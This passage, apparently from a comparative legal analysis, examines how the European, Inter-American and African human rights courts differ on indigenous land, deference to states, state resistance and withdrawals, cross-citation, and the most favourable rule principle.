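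A veto also requires someone who can speak for the people. Kenya pointed to splinter groups among the Ogiek, and Suriname questioned whether the clan captains represented the Saramaka. The Inter-American Court answered that a people chooses its representatives by its own customs. This rule stops a government from picking a compliant leader, but it does not help much when the people are divided.

### Why the European applicants lost

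Europe has indigenous peoples too, including the Sami of northern Scandinavia and the Inuit of Greenland. People often cite four cases as evidence that the European Convention does not protect these peoples' land, but the cases ended for different reasons.

| Case | Outcome | Did the judges assess the claim to the land? |
|---|---|---|
| *G. and E. v. Norway* (1983) | Inadmissible as "manifestly ill-founded" | Yes, briefly |
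| *Hingitaq 53 v. Denmark* (2006) | Inadmissible | Not the removal itself, only the compensation |
| *Handölsdalen Sami Village v. Sweden* (2010) | Property claim inadmissible in 2009; violation in 2010 over slow proceedings | Only whether the grazing right counted as a possession |
| *Chagos Islanders v. the United Kingdom* (2012) | Inadmissible | No |

The term "inadmissible" can mislead here because in Strasbourg it covers both complaints that arrive too late or concern events before the treaty applied and complaints that the judges have considered and found clearly weak.

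*G. and E.*, a case of the latter kind, is an old and cautious ruling on substance. Two Sami objected to a dam on the Alta river that would flood reindeer pastures. The former European Commission accepted that Article 8 can protect a minority's way of life. But the dam would flood less than three square kilometres, and the Commission thought Norway's economic interest justified it.

The Inughuit of northern Greenland had to leave their settlement in 1953 to make room for an American air base. Denmark was not yet bound by the First Protocol, so the Court could not judge the removal. It could examine the compensation that Danish courts later awarded, and found that those courts had struck a fair balance. Britain removed the Chagos islanders from their Indian Ocean archipelago between 1967 and 1973. They lost their case because they had settled their claims in return for compensation in the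 1980s. Neither case shows that such a removal would be lawful today.

In *Handölsdalen*, Swedish landowners had sued Sami villages to stop their reindeer from grazing on private land in winter, and the Swedish courts held that the villages had no right to graze them there. The European Court therefore found that the villages had no "possession" protected by the First Protocol. It later ruled for the villages only on the length of the Swedish proceedings, which had taken more than thirteen years.

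Under *Awas Tingni*, long possession should be enough for a people to obtain recognition, whatever the national land register shows, whereas *Handölsdalen* requires them first to have a right that national law recognises. The two courts differ in how they interpret property, not just in the cases they received. Still, the European approach does not exclude collective ownership. In 1996 the European Commission of Human Rights accepted that hunting and fishing rights claimed by Swedish Sami villages could be possessions, but it rejected the case because the villages had not tried the national courts.

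### One gold mine

A foreign company wants a 25-year licence for an open-pit gold mine. The mine would occupy a third of a people's territory and displace two villages. The government has held meetings and the company has offered a share of the profits, but the people have refused.

In Saramaka territory, the refusal should end the project, since a mine of this size requires consent under every version of the threshold. If Suriname granted the licence anyway, the Saramaka could complain to the Inter-American Court, which still supervises compliance with its judgment. Officials might not stop the company, however. Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting* reports that the government was neither seeking consent nor carrying out impact assessments. On land used by the Tagaeri in Ecuador, officials would have nobody to ask for consent and should refuse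 the licence at once.

The Ogiek could rely on a binding order that Kenya consult them according to their customs. Their refusal would be a veto only if the African Court adopted the consent rule from *Endorois*. If the company already had its licence, the 2022 order would require negotiations and, if these failed, the return of the land. Another Kenyan people would have to complain to the African Commission, which would probably apply *Endorois* but could only recommend that Kenya cancel the licence.

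If Sami herders in Norway brought a case, the European Court would probably treat their recognised grazing right as a possession. It would then ask whether Norway had struck a fair balance between the herders' interests and the public interest, taking account of compensation and leaving the government a wide margin of appreciation. The herders' refusal to consent would count but would not be decisive. They would have a stronger case under Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects minority cultures. Norway's Supreme Court relied on that article in 2021 to invalidate the licences for two wind farms on reindeer pastures at Fosen. A Swedish Sami village whose grazing right was in dispute would first have to prove that right in the Swedish courts.

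## How much each court demands of states, and how states have resisted

Lawyers often explain the differences between the regional systems by how far each court trusts governments. The European Court leaves states a margin of appreciation, the Inter-American Court expects national authorities to apply its own reading of the American Convention, and the African bodies do some of each. This explanation accounts fairly well for the rulings on marriage, but not for those on several other questions.

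### Handyside and the European margin

In 1971 Richard Handyside, a London publisher, was about to bring out *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with a 26-page section on sex. The police seized more than a thousand copies, magistrates fined him £50 for holding obscene books for sale, and the authorities destroyed the stock. In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court found no violation of his freedom of expression, by thirteen votes to one.

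The Court reasoned that Europe had no uniform conception of morals, and that national authorities could judge better than international judges how to protect morals because they were in "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries". The Court would still supervise how they used this freedom. Handyside pointed out that the book circulated freely in most member states, but the judges answered that each state could choose whether to restrict it. *A, B and C v. Ireland*, which let Irish moral views outweigh a European consensus on abortion, was therefore less new than its dissenters claimed.

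Later judgments added factors that widen or narrow the margin:

| Wider margin | Narrower margin |
|---|---|
| European states' laws differ | European states' laws largely agree |
| The case raises a sensitive moral question or one of general economic policy | The case concerns an intimate part of someone's life or identity |
| The state has to balance two Convention rights | The state treats people differently because of their sex or sexual orientation |
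| National lawmakers and judges weighed the interests carefully | They hardly considered the applicant's interests |

These factors often conflict, and the Court has no rule for ranking them. In the Irish case, the consensus and the intimacy of the decision supported a narrow margin, but the moral sensitivity of abortion supported a wide one. Judge Jan De Meyer wrote in 1997 that the Court should banish the margin of appreciation from its reasoning, because states should not decide what is acceptable where human rights are concerned. Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli international lawyer, objected more narrowly in 1999. He accepted deference on policies that affect the whole population, but not when a majority restricts a minority that cannot protect itself through elections.

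Fenwick and Fenwick (2024), in *Relying on Human Rights Treaties to establish access to Same-sex registered Partnerships*, raise a similar objection to the Court's treatment of same-sex couples. They argue that by counting national laws, the Court lets the prejudices of national majorities influence its judgments. They also think it counts laws largely to avoid alienating states with strong religious or cultural positions. A defender of the margin could reply that a judgment protects nobody if the government ignores it. That is a reason to choose cases and remedies carefully, but it does not show that the Convention permits the government's conduct.

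Governments used Protocol 15 to write the margin of appreciation into the European Convention after a dispute over prisoners' right to vote. In 2005 the Court ruled against Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners, and in 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep it. Britain then chaired a conference in Brighton in 2012, which led to the protocol. The foreword to Almutawa and Magliveras (2025), *A Comparison of the European, Inter-American, African and Arab Human Rights Courts*, describes the protocol as reassurance for doubters and notes that Britain has the lowest rate of applications per head of any member.

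Protocol 15 gave states only modest reassurance, since it mentions the margin only in the preamble and makes it subject to the Court's supervision. The Court still ruled against Russia in *Fedotova* seventeen months after the protocol took effect. The protocol did not satisfy British critics for long either. Robert Jenrick campaigned for the Conservative leadership in 2024 on leaving the Convention, and the party adopted that policy the following year.

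### Conventionality control from Chile to Uruguay

In September 1973, days after Chile's military coup, police shot Luis Almonacid Arellano, a teacher and Communist Party member, outside his home. Chilean courts later closed the case under an amnesty the military government had decreed in 1978. In *Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* (2006), the Inter-American Court held that the American Convention does not allow amnesties for crimes against humanity, so Chilean judges should not have applied this one. It told national judges to carry out "a sort of" conventionality control, which means checking the domestic laws they apply against the Convention.

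In *Gelman v. Uruguay* (2011), the Court extended the duty of conventionality control from judges to every public authority. The case concerned María Claudia García, who was pregnant when agents abducted her in Buenos Aires in 1976 and took her to Montevideo. She disappeared after giving birth, and a policeman's family brought up her daughter. A Uruguayan statute of 1986 blocked most prosecutions for such crimes, and voters had declined to overturn it in 1989 and 2009. The Court held that these votes did not make the statute compatible with the Convention.

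Roberto Gargarella, an Argentine constitutional theorist, objected that the Court had treated a law that citizens debated and twice voted on the same as an amnesty that generals gave themselves. The victims of a kidnapping should not lose their right to an investigation just because most voters want to move on. But his objection has some force, because a court that gives no weight to how a law was made will struggle to explain why elected legislators should accept its reading of a vague treaty article.

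In a further order in 2013, the Court said that a state that loses a case must carry out the whole judgment. It said that all other parties to the Convention must also follow the Court's interpretation when their authorities apply the treaty.

This goes beyond Article 68, which covers only the parties to a case. The Court's best argument rests on Articles 1 and 2, which oblige every party to secure the rights and adapt its laws. A state that waits to do so until it loses a case leaves its people unprotected in the meantime. But those articles bind a state to the Convention, not to every reading of it. That makes it easy to defend a duty to take the Court's interpretation seriously, but harder to defend a duty to follow it in every case.

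The contrast with Europe is also smaller than the two doctrines suggest. Fenwick and Fenwick point out that other European states have a duty under Article 1 of their Convention to implement a ruling such as *Fedotova*. The European Court, however, asks parliaments to change the law and usually leaves the method to them, while the Inter-American Court directly tells national judges and officials to act before parliament does.

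### The African middle position

In *Prince v. South Africa*, the case of the Rastafarian who wanted to become an attorney, the government argued that the African Commission should leave cannabis policy to the state. It cited the margin of appreciation and subsidiarity, the principle that national authorities have the main responsibility for securing rights. The Commission upheld the cannabis ban and agreed that a state knows its own society's needs and resources better than the Commission does. But it rejected the government's version of the two doctrines, which would have removed the Commission's power to supervise.

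The African Court has also allowed states a margin of appreciation, for instance over how Rwanda defined genocide denial, but it gave Mali none over marriage and inheritance, where the Maputo Protocol sets specific rules. Neither African body regularly counts how many states have a particular law, as the European Court does, and neither has developed a doctrine as strong as the Inter-American Court's conventionality control.

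Their influence on states outside a case depends more on persuasion. Alice Banens, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, told Justice Info that national judges can follow the African Court's reading of the Charter. She cited the ECOWAS Court, which drew on the African Court's advisory opinion on vagrancy when it ruled that Sierra Leone must repeal its vagrancy law.

### What deference leaves unexplained

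If deference decided the outcomes, the Inter-American Court would be the stricter court on every question. The record is more mixed:

| Outcome | Does deference explain it? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Europe does not require same-sex marriage | Largely | The wording of Article 12 |
| Europe accepted Ireland's abortion restrictions | Yes, because of moral sensitivity | The Convention does not specify when life begins |
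| The Inter-American Court did not rule on El Salvador's abortion ban | No | The Convention protects life "in general, from the moment of conception" |
| Chile lost over a film that Austria could have banned | Only on the European side | The American Convention prohibits prior censorship |
| Europe has not recognised ancestral land without title | Only in part | Few cases, and a narrow definition of possessions |
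| Africa has no ruling on same-sex couples | No | No suitable case has reached a decision |

*Beatriz v. El Salvador* is the hardest case for the theory. The Inter-American Court claims that its interpretations of the Convention guide every authority in the region, yet it did not say whether the Convention allows a complete ban on abortion. It also did not say, as a European judge might have, that states may choose their own abortion laws.

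The treaty text explains part of this restraint. A court that reads Article 4(1) as protecting prenatal life to some degree has to weigh that protection against the woman's rights. But the Court had already held in *Artavia Murillo* that the protection is not absolute, so the text did not prevent it from condemning a ban with no exceptions. Fear of a hostile reaction or difficulty finding a majority could also explain the result, but the judgment does not show which of these mattered.

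The treaty texts explain less of the difference between the courts on marriage, because both conventions refer to "men and women" and the courts still reached opposite conclusions. Fenwick and Fenwick doubt that the wording of Article 12 of the European Convention determined the European result. But the American article adds that conditions for marriage must not discriminate, which made the Inter-American Court's ruling somewhat easier.

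Another rival explanation is the docket, the set of cases that reaches each court. The Inter-American Court had issued 470 contentious judgments and 32 advisory opinions in 47 years, according to La Prensa's *El continente trae sus litigios a Panamá*. The European Court has issued more than 25,000 judgments. It can decide one narrow point at a time, as it did between *Schalk and Kopf* and *Fedotova*, because another couple will soon bring the next case. A court that hears far fewer cases has more reason to announce general rules, and conventionality control extends those rules to states that may never appear before the court.

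The Inter-American and African systems also differ in how cases reach their courts. *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power* (Tardzenyuy, 2026) explains that the Inter-American Commission changed its rules in 2001 so that a case goes to the Court by default if a state that accepts the Court's jurisdiction ignores the Commission's recommendations. Only an absolute majority of commissioners can decide otherwise. The African Commission has no such default, and its three referrals produced the African Court's only judgment on indigenous land.

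The people who bring cases to the African Court differ from country to country. Banens says that most of the Tanzanian cases came from prisoners, who heard about the Court from each other, and that politicians and businessmen brought most of those from Benin and Côte d'Ivoire. In Mali, she thinks, word spread among trade unionists. The Court has not yet decided a case on the merits against Niger, The Gambia or Guinea-Bissau, although all three accept individual complaints. Opening a court to individuals therefore does not ensure that anyone will bring a case about abortion or gender recognition.

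Regional history explains where the doctrines came from. Tardzenyuy cites the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that new democracies in post-war Europe supported a human rights court to guard against a return to dictatorship. Its judges could usually assume that national parliaments and courts were acting in good faith. The Inter-American Court's first contentious judgments concerned disappearances in Honduras, and for years it dealt with governments whose police, armies and courts had protected killers. Distrust made sense in those cases, but it is a weaker reason for overriding an elected legislature on marriage, where the Court needed the argument about minorities that Benvenisti makes.

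Of these explanations, the treaty's wording seems to matter most where it is specific, as on film censorship. Deference to states matters more where two treaties use general or similar words. Where a court has not ruled on a question, it is usually because no case on it has reached the court.

### Resistance in the Americas

In April 2019 the right and centre-right governments of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Paraguay sent a joint declaration to the Inter-American Commission. They said they supported the regional system but asked its bodies to respect subsidiarity, apply the sources of international law strictly and recognise a margin of appreciation. They also wanted remedies to be proportionate and respect national constitutions, and asked the bodies to take account of each country's political, economic and social realities.

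The declaration came fifteen months after OC-24/17 and used the language of the European doctrine that the opinion had rejected. But it did not mention same-sex couples, abortion or any particular judgment. Argentina, Brazil and Colombia already had same-sex marriage, so the opinion gave them little to resist on that point. The declaration's request about remedies fits an older dispute better than it fits a reaction to the opinion.

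Argentine courts ordered two journalists to pay damages for reporting that President Carlos Menem had an unacknowledged son. In *Fontevecchia and D'Amico v. Argentina* (2011), the Inter-American Court ruled for the journalists and ordered Argentina to revoke the civil judgment. Argentina's Supreme Court refused in February 2017, holding that the Inter-American Court could not act as a further court of appeal or order the Supreme Court to undo a final decision. The Inter-American Court then suggested that a note on the judgment might be enough, and the Supreme Court had one added that December.

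Other national courts went further. In 2013, Uruguay's Supreme Court struck down parts of a law that Congress had passed after *Gelman* to reopen prosecutions. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal declared unenforceable a 2008 judgment about dismissed judges and urged the government to leave the Convention. The courts that refused to apply OC-24/17 were in an easier position because no judgment against their own state required them to allow same-sex marriage.

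A few governments tried to leave altogether or to close off individual complaints. The table includes the African withdrawals, because the disputes behind them can then be compared:

| State | Step | Dispute behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Trinidad and Tobago, 1998 | Denounced the American Convention | Delays to executions |
| Peru, 1999 | Tried to leave the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction | Military trials of civilians |
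| Venezuela, 2012 | Denounced the American Convention | Cases about judges, prisoners and an opposition politician |
| Dominican Republic, 2014 | Constitutional Tribunal declared the acceptance of jurisdiction invalid | Nationality of people of Haitian descent |
| Rwanda, 2016 | Withdrew individual access to the African Court | Prosecution of Victoire Ingabire |
| Tanzania, 2019 | Withdrew individual access | Many judgments, mostly on criminal trials |
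| Benin, 2020 | Withdrew individual access | A property dispute, after cases by an opposition figure |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2020 | Withdrew individual access | Prosecution of Guillaume Soro |
| Tunisia, 2025 | Withdrew individual access | Presidential decrees, judges and detained opponents |

None of these steps followed a ruling on same-sex couples, gender recognition, abortion, religious insult or indigenous land. Ingabire's case involved genocide denial, but Rwanda objected to her being able to sue at all. The Dominican dispute comes closest to a social question. The tribunal acted two weeks after the Inter-American Court published a judgment on the expulsion of Haitians and Dominicans of Haitian descent. The Dominican government never denounced the Convention, and the Court still treats the country as subject to its jurisdiction.

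Withdrawal is not always permanent. Peru returned in 2001, after President Alberto Fujimori fell. In Venezuela, the opposition-controlled legislature sent the OAS a new ratification in 2019. Its validity is disputed, but La Prensa reported that the Court held a hearing in May 2026 on a Venezuelan case about detention and due process.

### Why African states withdrew individual access

Rwanda's notice reached the African Union on 3 March 2016, when the Court was about to hear Ingabire's case. The government said that fugitives convicted of genocide were using the Court to rehabilitate themselves. It denied that Ingabire's case was the reason, but Tardzenyuy is rightly sceptical of this denial. No judgment against Rwanda had provoked the notice, since the Court did not rule on her complaint until the following year.

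Côte d'Ivoire's motive for withdrawing is clearer still. On 22 April 2020 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered it to suspend arrest warrants against Soro, a presidential candidate. Côte d'Ivoire deposited its withdrawal on 29 April, according to a Court document. The government complained of "serious and intolerable actions", and Ivorian judges sentenced Soro in his absence to twenty years in prison. According to Banens, Tunisia said explicitly that it considered the rulings against it politically motivated.

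By 2024 Tanzania had lost far more often than any other state, with violations found in 59 of its 124 completed cases. Tardzenyuy attributes its withdrawal to the accumulated losses and cites *Ally Rajabu v. Tanzania*, which ordered it to abolish the mandatory death penalty. But the African Court gave that judgment on 28 November 2019, two weeks after the date on Tanzania's notice of withdrawal, so it cannot have been a cause. The broader explanation is plausible, though Tanzania complained that applicants were going to the Court before using its national courts.

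Benin's withdrawal fits an order from February 2020 better than a later one about excluding opposition candidates from elections. In February the Court told Benin to suspend the transfer of a businessman's land, and in its withdrawal letter the government accused the Court of disturbing the legal order and making the country less attractive to investors. Legalbrief's *Benin and Ivory Coast withdraw AfCHPR declarations* links the withdrawal to the election order, but reports Benin's reply that it had given notice on 16 March 2020, before that order.

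A withdrawal takes effect after a year and does not end pending cases, as Human Rights Watch (2025) noted when Tunisia withdrew. On 13 November 2026 the Court was still deciding a complaint that four relatives of the opposition figure Sébastien Ajavon had filed against Benin in 2019. The Court rejected it because the relatives had not tried the Beninese courts, not because Benin had withdrawn, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Pourquoi la CADHP a déclaré irrecevable une requête de 4 proches d'Ajavon* (2026) reports.

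This kind of exit is easy under the African rules because a state can stop individuals from bringing cases against it while remaining a party to the Charter and the Court's protocol. When Peru tried to withdraw from the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction in 1999, the Court held that it could do so only by denouncing the whole American Convention. A European state would likewise have to denounce the whole European Convention to leave its court's jurisdiction.

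Tardzenyuy concludes that governments accept outside judges only until a case threatens their power. That fits the five withdrawals better than the states that stayed. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have military governments and have left ECOWAS, yet they still let individuals sue them in the African Court. Mali continued to allow this after losing the case on its family code, the Court's main ruling on a contested social question.

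States resist rulings on social questions in other ways. National judges decline to apply them, legislators write bans into constitutions, and the African Union's ministers forced the Commission to withdraw an NGO's observer status. The draft family charter is another form of resistance, meant to prevent rulings that African bodies have not yet made. These methods have fewer drawbacks for a government than leaving a court, and a ruling on marriage rarely threatens its hold on power the way releasing a rival candidate might.

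### Russia and the other European governments

Russia passed a law in December 2015 that let its Constitutional Court declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable. The court did so in 2016 for a ruling on prisoners' votes and in 2017 for an award of about €1.9 billion to shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up. Constitutional amendments in July 2020 then barred the enforcement of international decisions that conflict with the Constitution.

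The same amendments described marriage as the union of a man and a woman. The European Court had not yet ruled on the three couples in *Fedotova*, so Russia was preparing for such a ruling. Russia left the system for a different reason, its invasion of Ukraine.

Democracies resist as well. Switzerland's parliament rejected a 2024 judgment on climate policy, and in May 2025 nine governments, led by Denmark and Italy, published a letter asking for more freedom to expel foreign criminals. On social questions, the pressure to resist often comes from churches and political parties. Fenwick and Fenwick report that, after *Fedotova*, the Moldovan Orthodox Church urged the government not to let same-sex couples register partnerships.

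### Has resistance changed later rulings?

A cautious judgment after governments protest is weak evidence that the protest worked. The treaty text, the facts or new judges may explain the caution just as well. The evidence would be stronger if a court became more lenient on the same legal question after governments objected, especially if it treated the objectors more gently than other states. Statements by the judges would also help.

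Europe has the most suggestive examples of a court yielding to pressure from states. In 2009 a chamber ruled unanimously against crucifixes in Italian classrooms. Ten governments intervened to support Italy, and in 2011 the Grand Chamber reversed the ruling by fifteen votes to two. In May 2012, a month after the Brighton conference, the Court upheld an Italian ban on voting by prisoners with longer sentences, though it refused Britain's request to abandon its 2005 ruling against the British ban. Neither case proves that pressure decided the outcome, because the Grand Chamber exists partly to correct chambers, and Italy's voting ban was narrower than Britain's.

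For *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (2020), Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten read the separate opinions in Grand Chamber judgments from 1999 to 2018 and picked out those in which judges accused the majority of quietly abandoning earlier protections. Such complaints became significantly more common in the second half of the period. This shows that some judges thought the Court was retreating, which is better evidence of a retreat than an outsider's impression. It does not show why the Court might have retreated, and dissenters have an incentive to describe a majority's ruling as a break with the past.

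The cases on same-sex couples suggest the opposite. The chamber in *Fedotova* ruled against Russia when Russia was still a member and had recently amended its constitution, and the later judgments went against Romania and Poland, which could still refuse to comply. On marriage, Fenwick and Fenwick's theory that the Court fears alienating states is hard to test, because a court that counts national laws out of principle and a court that fears a large group of hostile governments would both wait until most states had changed their laws.

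The Inter-American Court clearly adjusted its remedy after Argentina's refusal in 2017, but it kept its finding that Argentina had violated the journalists' rights. The 2019 declaration had no obvious effect at first. In February 2020 the Court found against Argentina, one of the five signatories, in *Lhaka Honhat*, and went further than in its earlier land cases. The declaration might have influenced the later result in *Beatriz*, but El Salvador had not signed it, and no judge attributed the result to political pressure in a published opinion.

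The African Court's judges have not visibly retreated. They ruled against Rwanda after it withdrew, and they have begun to supervise compliance more closely. allAfrica's *African Court Clears 29 Human Rights Cases* (2026) counts 14 compliance reviews in the session that ended in September 2026. But fewer cases now reach the Court. Amnesty International reports that the average number of new complaints has fallen since 2020, mainly because of the withdrawals by Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire. Those governments were protecting themselves from prisoners and political opponents, but closing the Court to individuals also shut out any same-sex couple or trans applicant who might have brought the first such case.

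## Whether cross-citation or the most favourable rule can settle the differences

Lawyers who want one answer from the three systems have two main hopes. Judges who cite each other's decisions might gradually come to agree. Where they do not, the pro homine principle, under which the norm more favourable to the person prevails, might settle the matter.

### Who cites whom

Sandholtz (2019), in *Human Rights Courts and Global Constitutionalism*, counted citations in the three courts' final judgments on the merits, from each court's first judgment through 2015. The Inter-American Court cited the European Court in 75% of its judgments and the UN Human Rights Committee in 36%. The African Court cited the other regional courts in 75% and the committee in 58%, but it had given only 12 judgments by then. The European Court cited the Inter-American Court in 60 of more than 18,000 judgments and the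 African bodies in 16.

The European Court's age explains part of this gap. It had issued more than 10,000 judgments by the time the Inter-American Court reached its hundredth, so it usually had precedents of its own. Regional courts cite the Human Rights Committee, but the Committee apparently does not use their rulings as reasons for its own conclusions, although it mentions them when recounting a case's history. Sandholtz left out advisory opinions, so his figures do not cover OC-24/17.

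African judges cite other courts less as their own case law grows. *In someone else's words* (Christensen, 2023) examined all 49 merits judgments that the African Court gave between June 2013 and December 2020, and found that 69% of them cited other international courts. There were 133 references to the European Court and 49 to the Inter-American Court. The African Court cited other courts less often once it had settled a question, and more often again when it reached a new one.

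Hamilton and Buyse (2018), in *Human Rights Courts as Norm-Brokers*, searched European judgments from 2007 to 2016 for the word "Inter-American", this time including separate opinions. They found it in 70 judgments, 16 from the first five years and 54 from the last five. They attribute the increase mainly to individual judges' approaches, and one judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, wrote 22 of these opinions. In another 13 judgments, the Inter-American material came mainly from outside groups that had intervened in the case. The increase therefore reflects one judge's interests more than the Court's method.

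### Authority, support and distinction

A count treats all citations alike, although judges use them in very different ways. (One of the 70 European judgments qualified because a footnote in a separate opinion gave the title of a book.)

A court cites a foreign ruling as authority when it takes its legal test from that ruling. The African Court did this in the case of Alex Thomas, a Tanzanian serving thirty years for armed robbery who had stood trial without a lawyer. To decide whether the state should have provided one, the court adopted four factors from European case law: the seriousness of the offence, the severity of the possible sentence, the complexity of the case, and the defendant's circumstances. Christensen shows that the court later presented these factors as its own.

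When a court cites another body's ruling as support, it has its own reasons for its decision and wants to show that others agree. In *Onyango Nganyi v. Tanzania* (2016), the African Court said it was "fortified in its reasoning" by decisions of the African Commission, the UN committee and the other two regional courts.

Tanzania defended its ban on independent candidates in *Mtikila* by citing *Castañeda Gutman v. Mexico* (2008), in which the Inter-American Court had accepted a rule that parties must nominate candidates. The African Court took this precedent seriously but distinguished it, meaning that it explained why the ruling did not fit the case. It reasoned that Mexicans could stand for a party without joining it, whereas Tanzanians could not, and ruled against the ban.

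### Is a common law of rights emerging?

The argument for convergence starts from the fact that the treaties all grew out of the Universal Declaration, use similar vague terms, and are subject to the same rules of interpretation. Cocan (2020), in *Judicial dialogue between international bodies protecting human rights*, argues that judges who compare their readings of such terms will tend towards common interpretations, which will lead to common standards. Sandholtz goes further and sees the beginnings of a worldwide constitutional order, with the Human Rights Committee as its point of reference. His view is supported by the systems' agreement on access to justice, on the right to know what happened to victims, and on proportionality as a test for restrictions.

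De Schutter (2017) argues more modestly that judges should consider outside rulings without treating them as binding. The courts themselves encourage this exchange. In 2023, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights published a joint law report with its European and Inter-American counterparts.

Among the disputed questions, indigenous land offers the best evidence of convergence. In *Saramaka*, the Inter-American Court cited African material on peoples' rights to natural resources. The African Commission then followed *Saramaka* in *Endorois*, and the African Court used Inter-American case law to interpret the Ogiek's rights to culture and existence.

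Elsewhere the courts borrow selectively. To judge whether a trial had lasted too long, the African Court took three factors from European case law and also cited older Inter-American judgments that used them. It did not cite the later Inter-American judgments, which since 2008 had added a fourth factor, the effect of the delay on the person. OC-24/17 took only the part about sterilisation from the European judgment on French trans applicants. In *Fedotova*, the European Court cited OC-24/17 in support of legal recognition for same-sex couples but did not follow it on marriage.

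This need not be dishonest. Judges cite what helps to explain their decision, and a court that rejects a foreign ruling has less reason to mention it unless one of the parties relies on it. But it means that citations show which rulings judges found useful, not that the courts agree. Cocan concedes that borrowing does not always lead to more protection, and that a lack of consensus ultimately limits what dialogue can achieve.

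Human rights bodies can also seem to agree because no two of them have decided comparable cases. Abrusci warned in 2017 that this was partly why they seemed to agree on sexual orientation, and she expected conflict over basic notions such as the family and discrimination. The Inter-American Court adopted OC-24/17 that November, and the bodies have been in open conflict over marriage ever since, despite citing one another.

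### Where the most favourable rule comes from

The pro homine principle does not depend on judges agreeing. Its main treaty basis is Article 29(b) of the American Convention, which preserves rights a state recognises in its own law or in other treaties.

The Inter-American Court developed the principle in Advisory Opinion OC-5/85, issued in 1985, on Costa Rica's requirement that journalists belong to an association. The American Convention permits fewer restrictions on expression than the European Convention or the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Court held that a state could not use the wider restrictions in another treaty to limit the freedom protected by the American Convention. Where two treaties apply to the same situation, it said, "the rule most favorable to the individual must prevail".

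The other systems have related provisions:

- **European Convention, Article 53.** Nothing in the Convention may limit rights that a state guarantees in its own law or in another agreement it has joined.
- **Maputo Protocol, Article 31.** The Protocol does not affect provisions more favourable to women's rights in national law or in other treaties that apply in the state.
- **African Charter, Articles 60 and 61.** The Commission must draw inspiration from international human rights law and take other sources into account, but neither article tells it to prefer the most protective one.

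Articles 29(b), 53 and 31 stop a state from using one treaty as an excuse to lower the protection it owes under another law, but they do not let the regional court enforce every right in another treaty. A woman who has a stronger right under a UN treaty keeps it, but she cannot ask the European Court to enforce that treaty.

The African Court has more freedom here. Its protocol lets it apply any relevant human rights treaty that the state has ratified, so an applicant can rely directly on the more favourable treaty. This helped Alex Thomas, because the African Charter does not mention free legal aid, but the Covenant does, and Tanzania had ratified it.

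### The rule as a procedure

One can state the principle in three steps. List the norms that bind this state on this question, compare how much protection each gives the person, and apply the one that gives the most. The results for the six questions are uneven:

| Question | Where the procedure picks an answer | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Spain, whose own law allows same-sex marriage although the European Convention does not require it | Peru, where the dispute is over what the American Convention means |
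| Gender recognition | Honduras, which must follow OC-24/17 under the judgment in *Vicky Hernández* | Turkey, because the Inter-American standard does not bind it |
| Abortion | The Gambia, under the Maputo Protocol, once it has withdrawn its reservations | El Salvador, where each side claims the rule for a different person |
| Blasphemy | Chile, which may not ban a film for adults in advance | Austria, if believers have a right not to be insulted |
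| Hate speech | Incitement to violence in the Americas, where the treaties already agree | Incitement to discrimination in the Americas |
| Indigenous land | Suriname, which had joined the two UN covenants | Sweden, which has not joined the main treaty on indigenous land |

The most favourable rule succeeds most clearly in the case of the Chilean film. Under OC-5/85, a state cannot use another treaty to weaken the American Convention's stricter ban on prior censorship. Chile is also a party to the Covenant, which does not expressly ban prior censorship. Without the rule, the government could have argued that the Covenant allowed it to keep the film from adults.

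In land cases, the Inter-American Court has applied Article 29(b) almost exactly as the procedure requires. It interpreted the right to property using Nicaragua's Constitution in *Awas Tingni* and the two covenants in *Saramaka*. The same steps give different results for Sami herders on either side of the border between Norway and Sweden. Norway has ratified Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which requires states to recognise indigenous peoples' ownership and possession of land they traditionally occupy. Sweden has not, so a herder there cannot put that treaty on the list.

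A defender can reply that judges may still use a treaty or foreign ruling that does not bind the state as guidance on what a vague right means. Christensen writes in *The Use of External Judicial Decisions among Regional Human Rights Courts* that the Inter-American Court consistently cites outside case law to seek the reading that most favours the person. This can justify a generous reading of an unclear article. But the most favourable rule then becomes a form of cross-citation and has the same weakness, because the outside ruling is only persuasive and the Swedish or Turkish judge can decline to follow it.

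Marriage in Peru raises a different problem, because OC-24/17 and Judge Vio Grossi's dissent interpret the same treaty article and there is no second norm to compare. Defenders of the most favourable rule would apply it to interpretations as well as norms, and would prefer the interpretation that opens marriage to more people. This is reasonable where both interpretations are plausible, but judges still have to decide whether the text allows the wider one, and Vio Grossi objected that it does not. If judges skipped that question, they would have to adopt any expansion of a right that an applicant proposed, and the limits that states negotiated would have no effect.

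### When two people invoke the rule

The procedure works best when one person wants something from the state and nobody else's rights are at stake. In most settings, for example, changing a trans woman's documents doesn't affect anyone else's rights. Abortion, hate speech and, on some views, blasphemy involve competing claims.

Ireland tested this before the European Court in *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992). Irish courts had forbidden two counselling agencies to give pregnant women information about abortion clinics in Britain. The government argued that Ireland gave the unborn more protection than the Convention did, and that the article now numbered 53 prevented the Court from using freedom of expression to reduce that protection. The Court ruled for the agencies by fifteen votes to eight. It answered that the ban had not stopped women from travelling and that the information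 was available elsewhere, so it did not have to decide whose right the article would favour if a ban did save unborn lives.

Costa Rica similarly defended its ban on in vitro fertilisation in *Artavia Murillo* by arguing that its Constitution protected life more broadly than the American Convention. The Inter-American Court answered in paragraph 259 that broader domestic protection cannot justify suppressing Convention rights. That must be right, because otherwise a state could escape any Convention right by declaring a stronger competing right. "Apply the higher protection" is therefore an incomplete instruction, because it does not specify whose protection counts.

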